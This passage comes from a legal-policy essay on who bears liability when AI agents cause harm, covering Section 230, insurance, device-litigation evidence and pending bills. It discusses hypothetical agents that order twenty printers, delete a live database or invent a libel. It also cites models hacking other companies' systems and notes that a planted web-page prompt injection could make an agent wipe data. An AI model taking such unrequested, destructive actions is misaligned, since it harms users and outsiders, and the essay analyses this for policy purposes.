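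The same problem affects how companies train models. Many pay contractors to write and rate answers. This makes the model safer, but it also makes its output look more like the company's own speech. Ratings from ordinary users may not have that legal effect, but users can manipulate a model, as they did with Microsoft's Tay chatbot. Henderson and colleagues note the irony that Congress passed Section 230 to stop the law from punishing companies that intervened.

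Liability law may also penalize a company for intervening, because some claims depend on what the company knew. A company that tests its model for libel creates evidence that it knew of the problem, so it might prefer not to test, or to add a warning instead of making the model more accurate.

Even for text, the choice is less stark than this. Under *Roommates.com*, a company can edit content and keep its immunity unless it helps make the content unlawful. It can remove a libel from a paragraph, for example, but loses protection if it adds a new one. Quoting also carries some legal risk. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of what not to do. They doubt that a court would grant immunity for that answer. Relying heavily on one source's words also makes it harder to defend against a copyright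 claim.

The argument about immunity mostly fails for purchases and deletions. An agent cannot order a printer by quoting somebody else, as a chatbot can when it answers a question. The command comes from the provider's software with or without a spending limit. The provider probably has no immunity to lose in cases A and B, so a safeguard can only reduce its costs.

If an agent sends exactly what its user dictated, the provider is very probably immune, but it may lose that protection if the agent rewrites the message. This gives developers a reason to choose safeguards that leave the wording alone, such as refusing to send a message or asking the user to check a claim. That seems reasonable when the claim is false, but it is less helpful to a user who wants to warn his contacts about a real problem and needs help describing it accurately.

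The concern about knowledge applies to every kind of act. If a provider's tests show that its coding agent sometimes deletes live data, the firm in case B can use the results to prove the loss was foreseeable. But refusing to test is a poor defence to negligence, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have found out. The buyer in case A does not need to prove knowledge if he sues for breach of contract.

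A company may also hesitate to fix its product while somebody is suing over it. Galasso and Luo (2024) report in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawyers advise medical device makers to be careful about redesigns during litigation, because a change can suggest that the original was defective. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove fault, but state rules vary.

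Henderson and colleagues propose reading subsection (c)(2) so that a good-faith effort to remove false speech never increases a company's liability. They would also have courts in AI libel cases ask whether the company followed standard practices for reducing the risk, rather than ask about its state of mind. Companies that followed the best practices would have a safe harbour.

That proposal may suit actions better than text. An auditor can check whether an agent has a spending cap or a tested backup far more easily than whether its developer did enough to prevent false statements. But keeping the list of practices up to date is difficult. Parchomovsky and Stein, whose work Galasso and Luo discuss, argue that courts' reliance on industry custom discourages new designs even when they are safer. A safe harbour could have the same effect if its list included only older safeguards.

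### What early dismissal is worth

Immunity also saves companies the cost of lawsuits they would win anyway. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites 2019 estimates from Engine, a group that represents start-ups, that asking a court to dismiss a case typically costs $15,000 to $40,000 and can cost $80,000, and that a case that goes further can cost hundreds of thousands. A company that would have to spend $300,000 to defeat a weak $50,000 claim will often settle, and may then remove the feature that led to the claim.

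This is why *California v. Meta* matters beyond social media. The case is part of litigation comprising thousands of lawsuits that allege Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but not others. Meta asked her for permission to appeal one of her orders immediately, and she refused. After a later order, Meta appealed without asking, arguing that it had a right to.

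The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal. A party can normally appeal only after final judgment, unless an order conclusively settles a question, the question is separate from the merits of the case, and an appeal after judgment would come too late to be effective. The order Meta appealed met none of these conditions, because the trial judge had said she might reconsider, the Section 230 question depended on the details of the plaintiffs' claims, and Meta could still raise the defence after judgment.

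Meta relied on the statute's provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The judges read this as a rule about which law prevails, not as immunity from trial.

Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt that more than 3,000 lawsuits can now proceed. He cites Kozinski's warning in *Roommates.com* that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" if courts did not resolve close cases in favour of immunity. Cope points out that the ruling also affects individual internet users who host other people's speech, because Section 230 protects them too.

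A trial judge can still follow Kozinski's advice, so a company loses only the chance to appeal immediately when the judge gets it wrong. If judges wrongly refuse to dismiss one meritless suit in ten, and each of those costs $300,000 to defend, the extra cost averages $30,000 per meritless suit, about as much as the original motion. That is a serious burden for a small company. But a defendant with a weak argument could also use an immediate appeal to delay a valid claim.

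Agent providers have less to lose from the ruling, since Section 230 probably doesn't cover cases A and B anyway. The ruling matters most when a user dictated a libel. Even then, the provider may struggle to get an early dismissal, because it first has to show who wrote the sentence. A message board usually shows the author's name next to the post, but with an agent, the supplier can allege that the model wrote the false part, and the judge will normally have to accept that allegation until the provider produces its records.

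### Prompts, limits and records

Confirmation prompts cost a provider little, because they mainly take up the user's time. They also shift responsibility to the user, since a buyer who approved an order for twenty printers has a weaker claim. Liability therefore gives providers a reason to add prompts even where they prevent little harm. A user who has to approve fifty harmless steps a day will probably stop reading the prompts, so the one before a harmful step may protect the provider more than the user. Courts could discourage this by asking whether a prompt showed the important facts, such as the total price, when the user could realistically have caught the mistake.

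Spending limits are harder to misuse. In case A, a $200 limit in the purchasing software would have blocked the order regardless of what the model generated. If the agent still bought the wrong printer, the limit would cap the loss. A similar safeguard in case B would block destructive commands on live data or back up the data first. In case C, the software could require approval before the agent emails more than ten people.

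Providers have reasons both to keep and not to keep logs of what the user asked, what the model generated and what the software did. To rely on Section 230, a provider sued for libel has to prove that the user dictated the statement. A log can supply that proof, but it can also show that the model invented the statement. Full immunity might lead to fewer records because providers would no longer need that proof. Liability could also lead to fewer records if providers expected their logs to hurt their defense more than help it.

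Research on medical devices suggests that records affect lawsuits. Manufacturers and healthcare providers report injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which usually makes the reports public. But from 1999 to 2019, it ran a separate system for about 100 types of device and never disclosed those reports. Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public reports significantly affected how likely manufacturers were to face litigation. Without public reports, injured people and their lawyers can't easily spot a pattern of failures. A provider that keeps its AI agent's failures private may avoid lawsuits in the same way, which is a reason not to leave record-keeping entirely up to providers.

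### Where the software runs

The ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* gives providers a reason to run agents on users' machines, but Section 230 may give them a small reason to run agents on servers instead. Henderson and colleagues note that a model running entirely offline might not count as a protected service, because it gives nobody access to a server. They add that a developer could easily fix this by having the model contact a server for something trivial, such as the current time.

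Neither rule has much to do with safety. Running an agent on the user's machine may keep the user's files more private, but it may also make it harder for the provider to stop a dangerous command or correct a fault for all users at once. An agent on the provider's servers is easier to supervise, but a single error could affect every customer. If the law rewards one arrangement for reasons unrelated to these risks, some developers will choose the less safe one.

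### What insurance can do

Insurance lets a provider trade a small chance of a ruinous loss for a regular payment. It can also preserve the provider's incentive to take care if the premium depends on its safeguards. In the worked example, an insurer would need at least $2,000 a year to cover the agent without the safeguard and $500 to cover it with the safeguard. If the insurer passed on the full difference, the provider would save $1,500 in premiums by spending $800 on the safeguard. If it charged every provider the same premium, the safeguard would not lower the provider's premium, and insurance would weaken the effect of liability.

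Henson writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that demand for insurance should rise as courts narrow immunity. She finds that the usual business policies leave gaps for injuries caused by algorithms, partly because they don't typically cover mental and emotional harm. She also notes that plaintiffs tend to sue defendants who have insurance and to frame their claims to fit the policy.

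Henson is mainly concerned with harm such as depression and self-harm. Agents in cases A, B and C cause financial losses, so the gaps in coverage would be different. A policy that covers damage to tangible property may not pay for a deleted database, since courts disagree about whether data counts as property. A policy for professional errors might fit better, depending on its exclusions. Insurers would also struggle to set prices, because agents keep changing and there is little history of claims involving them. One faulty update could cause thousands of claims on the same day, and insurers prefer independent losses.

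Full immunity would remove most of the provider's need for this insurance. The users and outsiders who bore the losses might buy their own, but the supplier in case C would have to insure against harm from software it had never heard of.

### Small companies and open-source developers

Supporters of immunity argue that liability favours large companies. Google can pay $300,000 to defend a lawsuit, but the same bill could close a start-up with four employees. The Cato Institute also cites a 2019 study by Masnick, which found that 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital music start-ups. Cato attributes the difference to Section 230, since music companies have only the weaker protection of the DMCA.

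The point about legal costs is convincing, but the comparison with music is not. A music service usually has to pay for licences before it can offer anything people want to hear, while users supply a social network's content for free. That could explain much of the difference even without Section 230.

There is also a case against exempting small companies. Deleting a database does the same harm whether the agent belongs to a start-up or to Google. A start-up with only $20,000 can't pay for most of the harm it might cause, so it already has too little reason to buy safeguards. Immunity would weaken that reason further and give companies that skip safeguards a price advantage over those that don't. Requiring modest insurance might deal with both problems, but only if insurers offered it at a price start-ups could afford.

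Open-source developers, by contrast, publish software that anyone can use and change. They may not know who uses it and can't require users to install a correction. They often charge nothing, so they have no fees from which to pay damages. A volunteer who could be held liable might reasonably stop publishing. A company that builds a commercial agent from the code usually knows much more about where the agent will run and what it can do. Holding that company responsible puts the cost on a business that can test the agent and charge for it.

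The opposing argument is that some open-source developers are large companies, and they choose default settings that many users never change. If publishing the code removed all liability, a company could release a dangerous agent for free and make money from support or hosting. A better rule would base liability on what the developer controlled and knew, and on whether it ran the agent for customers.

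Section 230 currently does little to help an open-source developer, because the harmful command comes from the developer's own model. Henderson and colleagues think a website that hosts other people's models is probably immune, but the models' creators may not be.

### When suppliers left the medical implant market

Some of the best evidence that liability can suppress useful products comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants and had far more money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including from types of implants that had caused no trouble.

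Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. They also fell relative to implant patents held by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the loss of supplies caused the decline, rather than falling demand for implants. The suppliers' patents on materials did not decline noticeably.

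In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents began to recover four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not estimate how many injuries the decline prevented.

They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where harms are hard to predict and start-ups may go bankrupt before they can pay. An AI company that supplies a model to hundreds of small agent developers could end up in DuPont's position if one of them caused harm and went bankrupt. It might then refuse to let start-ups use its model for payments or database work.

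The comparison is useful but doesn't support immunity for agent providers in general. DuPont sold a general-purpose material and made little of its money from implants, so leaving the market cost it little. An AI company probably earns too much from agents to give them up so easily. Its model also generates the command that does the damage, whereas DuPont didn't design the jaw implants made with its material. Congress protected suppliers only if they stayed out of design and manufacture. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be to exempt companies that rent out servers or supply standard software components.

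### What happened when device makers were sued directly

Galasso and Luo later studied lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves. They followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and compared major product liability litigation with applications to the FDA for new products. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to submit an application for the type of device at issue. Other companies making that type of device also submitted fewer applications, but the drop was smaller.

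The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies did not file fewer patents, and more of their patents concerned safety. Products introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer, with fewer reports of deaths and injuries.

Earlier studies also found that liability could encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that companies with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. Galasso and Luo (2017) found that medical device patents fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to want safer equipment.

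These studies suggest that suing the company that designs a product can delay new versions but make them safer, whereas suing a distant supplier can shut down useful work. An agent provider is usually more like the designer, but the effects would probably differ in size. Device companies need the FDA's approval and face large claims for bodily injury. Agent providers can change their software within days, and contracts and the economic loss rule block many of the claims they would otherwise face. Both the delay and the safety improvement could therefore be smaller.

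### What happened after Congress narrowed Section 230

FOSTA, the 2018 sex trafficking exception to Section 230, is the most direct test of what companies do when they lose some of their immunity. Craigslist closed its US personals section on 23 March 2018, two days after Congress passed the law and before the president signed it. The closure removed ordinary personal advertisements along with the many that offered paid sex. On 6 April, federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for advertisements for paid sex, in a money laundering case.

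In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher compared cities where people had used the two sites heavily with cities where they had used them less. They found no effect of the closures on reports of sex trafficking, prostitution arrests, murders of women or rapes. Within a month, other sites, many of them abroad, had gained nearly as many advertisements and visitors as the two had lost. The researchers stress that they measured the effects of the closures, not of the law as a whole.

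Murders did not rise, though critics of the law had predicted they would. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp had estimated that Craigslist's earlier erotic services section reduced murders of women by 17.4% because it helped sex workers move indoors and find safer clients. *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* challenges their methods. But their estimate could be right even though murders did not rise, since sex workers who moved to another site may have kept some of that protection.

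One study points to a benefit. In *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues found that prices for the youngest group of people sold for sex rose by 7% to 17% relative to older groups. They interpret this as a sign that fewer minors were on the market. The evidence is indirect, because the review sites they used listed nobody as under 18. The paper is also an unpublished draft marked not for citation, so it deserves less weight than finished work.

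The new law led to little litigation at first. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, found that prosecutors had used the crime it created only once. One person had sought damages under the law, and a court had dismissed the case. Officials said older laws had worked well enough. The move to foreign sites also made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. So companies changed their behaviour because they thought they might be sued or prosecuted, well before anyone had won a case.

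Many sex workers lost accounts they had used for work. Reason (2024) presents a national survey of 440 sex workers by Melissa Ditmore and her team as confirming that losing online platforms made sex workers' lives worse. Such a survey can show how people experienced the change, but it can't easily separate the effect of FOSTA from that of the Backpage seizure.

FOSTA's effects are most relevant to agents that carry messages. A provider that faced liability for every libel its users dictated might remove the email tool, as Craigslist removed its personals. The parallel is weaker for purchases and deletions, because a provider can block its own software's commands with a fixed limit, and the usual penalty for failure is damages. Craigslist had to judge advertisements written by strangers, and a mistake could lead to criminal charges.

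Users might also move to foreign agents if American providers became too cautious or expensive. This would be riskier than switching to another advertising site, because an agent needs the user's passwords and payment details. Businesses in particular would have reason to hesitate before giving those to a company they could not easily sue.

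## Proposals to grant or deny immunity by statute

Congress could change the outcome of cases like A, B and C by changing who is immune or who is liable. Removing AI companies' Section 230 immunity would do little for the buyer in case A, because Section 230 almost certainly doesn't block his claim now. A new right to sue, or a ban on the terms that make him pay, could help him a good deal. None of the main federal proposals has become law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

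### Taking Section 230 away

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), would remove an online service's immunity whenever the "conduct underlying the claim" involved the service's use or provision of generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system that can produce new text, images or other media from prompts or other data that a person provides.

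That definition mentions only media, but it covers any system that can produce them, whatever action caused the harm. The bill could therefore apply to purchases and deletions. A coding agent, for example, can write text, so it would qualify even when the complaint is that it deleted a database.

The bill would still change little in cases A and B, where it would remove a defence that would very probably fail anyway. In case C, if the model invented the insolvency, the bill would remove the remaining doubt about immunity. It would make the most difference if the user dictated the false email. The provider would then lose its immunity for delivering someone else's words unchanged, while an ordinary email company that delivered the same message would keep its immunity. The supplier would still have to win its case under libel law.

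The bill would also treat providers and users differently. Section 230 protects both, but the bill's exception covers only claims against providers. If an agent copied a libel word for word from a web page, the owner of the email account could still claim immunity, but the provider could not. The provider of a generative AI tool that filters email would lose the protection of paragraph (c)(2)(B), because the bill preserves only (c)(2)(A).

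Blumenthal argued that AI companies should take responsibility for their "business decisions", according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*. The think tank R Street replied that the user should be liable. The first example in its *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* is someone using ChatGPT to edit an essay. The objection is fair if the writer put the libel in the essay himself, but it does not answer cases A and B, where the user is one of the people harmed.

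Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late 2023. A coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the bill would threaten free expression and content moderation, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

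Other bills would end Section 230 for everyone. Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced one in December 2025 that would repeal it two years after enactment. Supporters of such deadlines hope to force Congress and the technology companies to agree on a replacement. Repeal would at least treat the email company and the agent provider alike. But it would revive the problem in *Stratton Oakmont*, because a provider that checked its users' messages for libel might be treated as the publisher of those messages.

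### A federal claim over defective AI

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley proposed in 2025, would create a new right to sue. The bill covers software that makes or facilitates "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions", so it clearly applies to agents. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. It would also be liable, even if it had been careful, for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous.

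The buyer in case A could argue that a spending limit in the purchasing software was a reasonable alternative design. If the provider had advertised that its agent stays within budget, the buyer could sue over that promise without proving carelessness. The provider would have trouble relying on its disclaimer or arbitration clause, because section 201 forbids terms that waive rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability.

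The most important provision for the customers in case B is the definition of harm, which includes "financial or reputational injury" and would probably let them avoid the economic loss rule. But only some of them could sue. The bill defines a claimant to include companies, and two of its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but section 301, which creates the right to sue, lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. This may be a drafting mistake. As written, the section excludes the firm in case B, any of its customers that are companies, and the supplier in case C.

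The firm might still benefit indirectly, because Section 201 also applies to limits on liability under state law. A court might therefore refuse to enforce a $2,400 cap on the firm's ordinary contract claim for its share of the $500,000 loss.

Users may dislike section 302 because, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The bill's definition of "deployer" covers anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes. Suppose the supplier in case C is a sole trader, who can sue as an individual, and the agent provider has gone bankrupt. The owner of the email account might then have to pay for a false statement that he neither wrote nor saw.

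Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* suggests that classifying AI systems as products would rule out Section 230 defences. But the bill never mentions Section 230, and courts have already applied Section 230 to a product liability claim in *M.P. v. Meta* and to federal claims in *eBay*. A provider could probably still use the defence if, for example, a user dictated a libel to its AI system.

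In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, compared AI with car brakes and aspirin, products that liability law has long covered. The bill goes further than this comparison suggests. The maker of faulty brakes typically pays for injuries and damaged property, but the bill would also cover purely financial losses. It would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which National Law Review says raises due process concerns. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill's status as only introduced.

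### Liability for what models do to outsiders

The newest proposals respond to incidents in which AI models entered other companies' systems. On 2 December 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which they have not yet introduced. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

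That rule is about actions, so it wouldn't matter whether a deletion is content. But neither the buyer in case A, who is the provider's customer, nor the firm in case B is a third party. The firm's customers are third parties, though the provider could argue that its agent acted against the firm's database and not against them. The supplier in case C fits the rule best if the model invented the insolvency. If the user dictated the lie, the result depends on whose intention counts, since the user meant to send it and the developer did not.

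The draft mainly sets safety rules for frontier models, the most advanced ones, so a start-up that builds an agent on another company's model might not be the developer who has to pay. Jacobs justified the bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" and described it as a minimum that states could exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI but criticize the 18-month delay before most of it would take effect.

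Two proposals from October 2026 also concern outsiders. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue (Nicholas Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). That bill might have covered the July incidents, but cases A, B and C involved no hacking.

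Senators who favour holding AI companies liable for attacks by rogue agents say this would give the companies more reason to stop them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position is at odds with much of his party and the White House.

Some supporters want strict liability, but often only for disasters. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that counts "actions" among a model's outputs. It would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or a defect. A $500,000 database loss is serious for one firm but hardly a catastrophe. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argues more broadly that the creators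 of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harms those models cause. That could help the outsiders in cases B and C if the law also counted lost money and reputation as harm.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would make an AI developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who has a licence and professional duties and exercises independent judgment.

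To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card, a document that describes the product's training data, test results and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, apart from certain trade secrets, and tell professionals about known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and it could lose its immunity for harm that a late update caused. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

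The bill's definition of an error includes an "action", but only one that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete. Those words describe statements better than they describe acts such as deletions. A second part of the definition suits agents better because it covers any failure to perform a task that the product is claimed to be able to do.

None of this would affect case A, where an ordinary shopper used the agent, or case B, since programmers don't usually need a licence. But if the user in case C was an accountant working for a client, and the model invented the insolvency, the supplier could lose its claim against the developer too, because the immunity is not limited to claims by clients.

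Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" and that professionals would remain responsible for checking what AI systems produce (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Making professionals responsible for checking makes sense when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis before acting on it, but less sense when an agent sends 300 emails before the accountant has seen any of them.

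Disclosing a fault is also a poor substitute for fixing it. A developer could announce that its agent sometimes invents facts in emails, leave the fault alone, and stay immune unless a court found that reckless. Trading immunity for disclosure has some merit, however, because it would make developers less reluctant to look for faults. Ramakrishnan raises the concern in a law review article that liability can cause this reluctance. The RISE Act had no co-sponsors and had made no progress since its introduction, according to AIP's April 2026 page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*.

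### Is an unrequested act a third party's use?

In March 2026 the White House published a framework of recommendations for Congress. One of them would stop states from making a developer answer for it when a third party breaks the law with the developer's model. By the same reasoning, a person who commits a crime with a hammer is responsible for it, not the hammer's maker. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, published by From the New World, makes a similar case for a federal law that clearly separates users' liability from researchers' liability.

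The user is a third party to the developer, so the recommendation applies to the dictated email in case C, where the user unlawfully used the agent to spread a libel. It would protect a provider even if the provider knew about the lie, much as Section 230 very probably does already.

It does not fit an act that nobody requested. The buyer in case A used the agent to buy one printer, which is lawful, and the firm in case B used an agent to work on software. If the model invented the insolvency, the user may have asked only for a routine message about late deliveries. In each case, the user had not asked for what caused the harm, and no third party used the model unlawfully.

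A developer could answer that whatever an agent does counts as the user's use of it. *Amazon v. Perplexity* gives that argument some support, because the Ninth Circuit treated the shopper as the one who entered Amazon's computers. But that shopper had wanted to visit the store. Even on the developer's reading, the rule wouldn't cover case A, because ordering twenty printers by mistake isn't unlawful. But it could cover the invented libel if a court held that the user had unlawfully published it by letting the agent send it.

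The wording of an immunity statute matters more when an attacker is involved. If a stranger plants text on a web page that causes a coding agent to wipe a database, the stranger is a third party and has arguably used the model unlawfully. Section 230 probably wouldn't protect the provider from a claim over the deletion, but a law based on the White House's recommendation might, even if the provider had left out an obvious safeguard. Congress could avoid this by defining use as an act that the user requested or approved, and by leaving developers liable for their own carelessness.

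Such a definition would also fit the administration's later statements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who formerly advised the White House on AI, argue that existing liability laws would keep AI safer than new rules would (Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Those laws can do so only if developers are liable for some of the harm. Eastland adds that few precedents establish who pays for damage caused by rogue agents.

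Federal law could also displace state rules on these questions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. If the draft overrode California's AB 316, developers there might again be able to argue that the AI had acted autonomously.

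### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | A: twenty printers | B: deleted database | C: the model invented the claim | C: the user dictated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting or repealing Section 230 | Almost no change | Almost no change | Removes the remaining doubt | Provider loses its immunity |
| AI LEAD Act | Buyer gains a claim | Individual customers gain a claim, and the firm's cap may fail | Supplier gains a claim only if it is an individual | Probably little change |
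| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably no change | May help the customers but not the firm | Probably helps the supplier | Unclear |
| RISE Act | No change | No change | Protects the developer if a licensed professional was serving a client | Probably no change |
| White House framework | Should not apply | Should not apply, unless an attacker caused the deletion | Should not apply | Protects the developer |

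None of these proposals would help the firm in case B much. Ramakrishnan suggests a change that courts could make without Congress. If a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, a plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Deleting a live database during routine work seems to qualify. The change would spare the firm and its customers a difficult argument about how the model was built, but they would still have to overcome the contract's cap and the economic loss rule.
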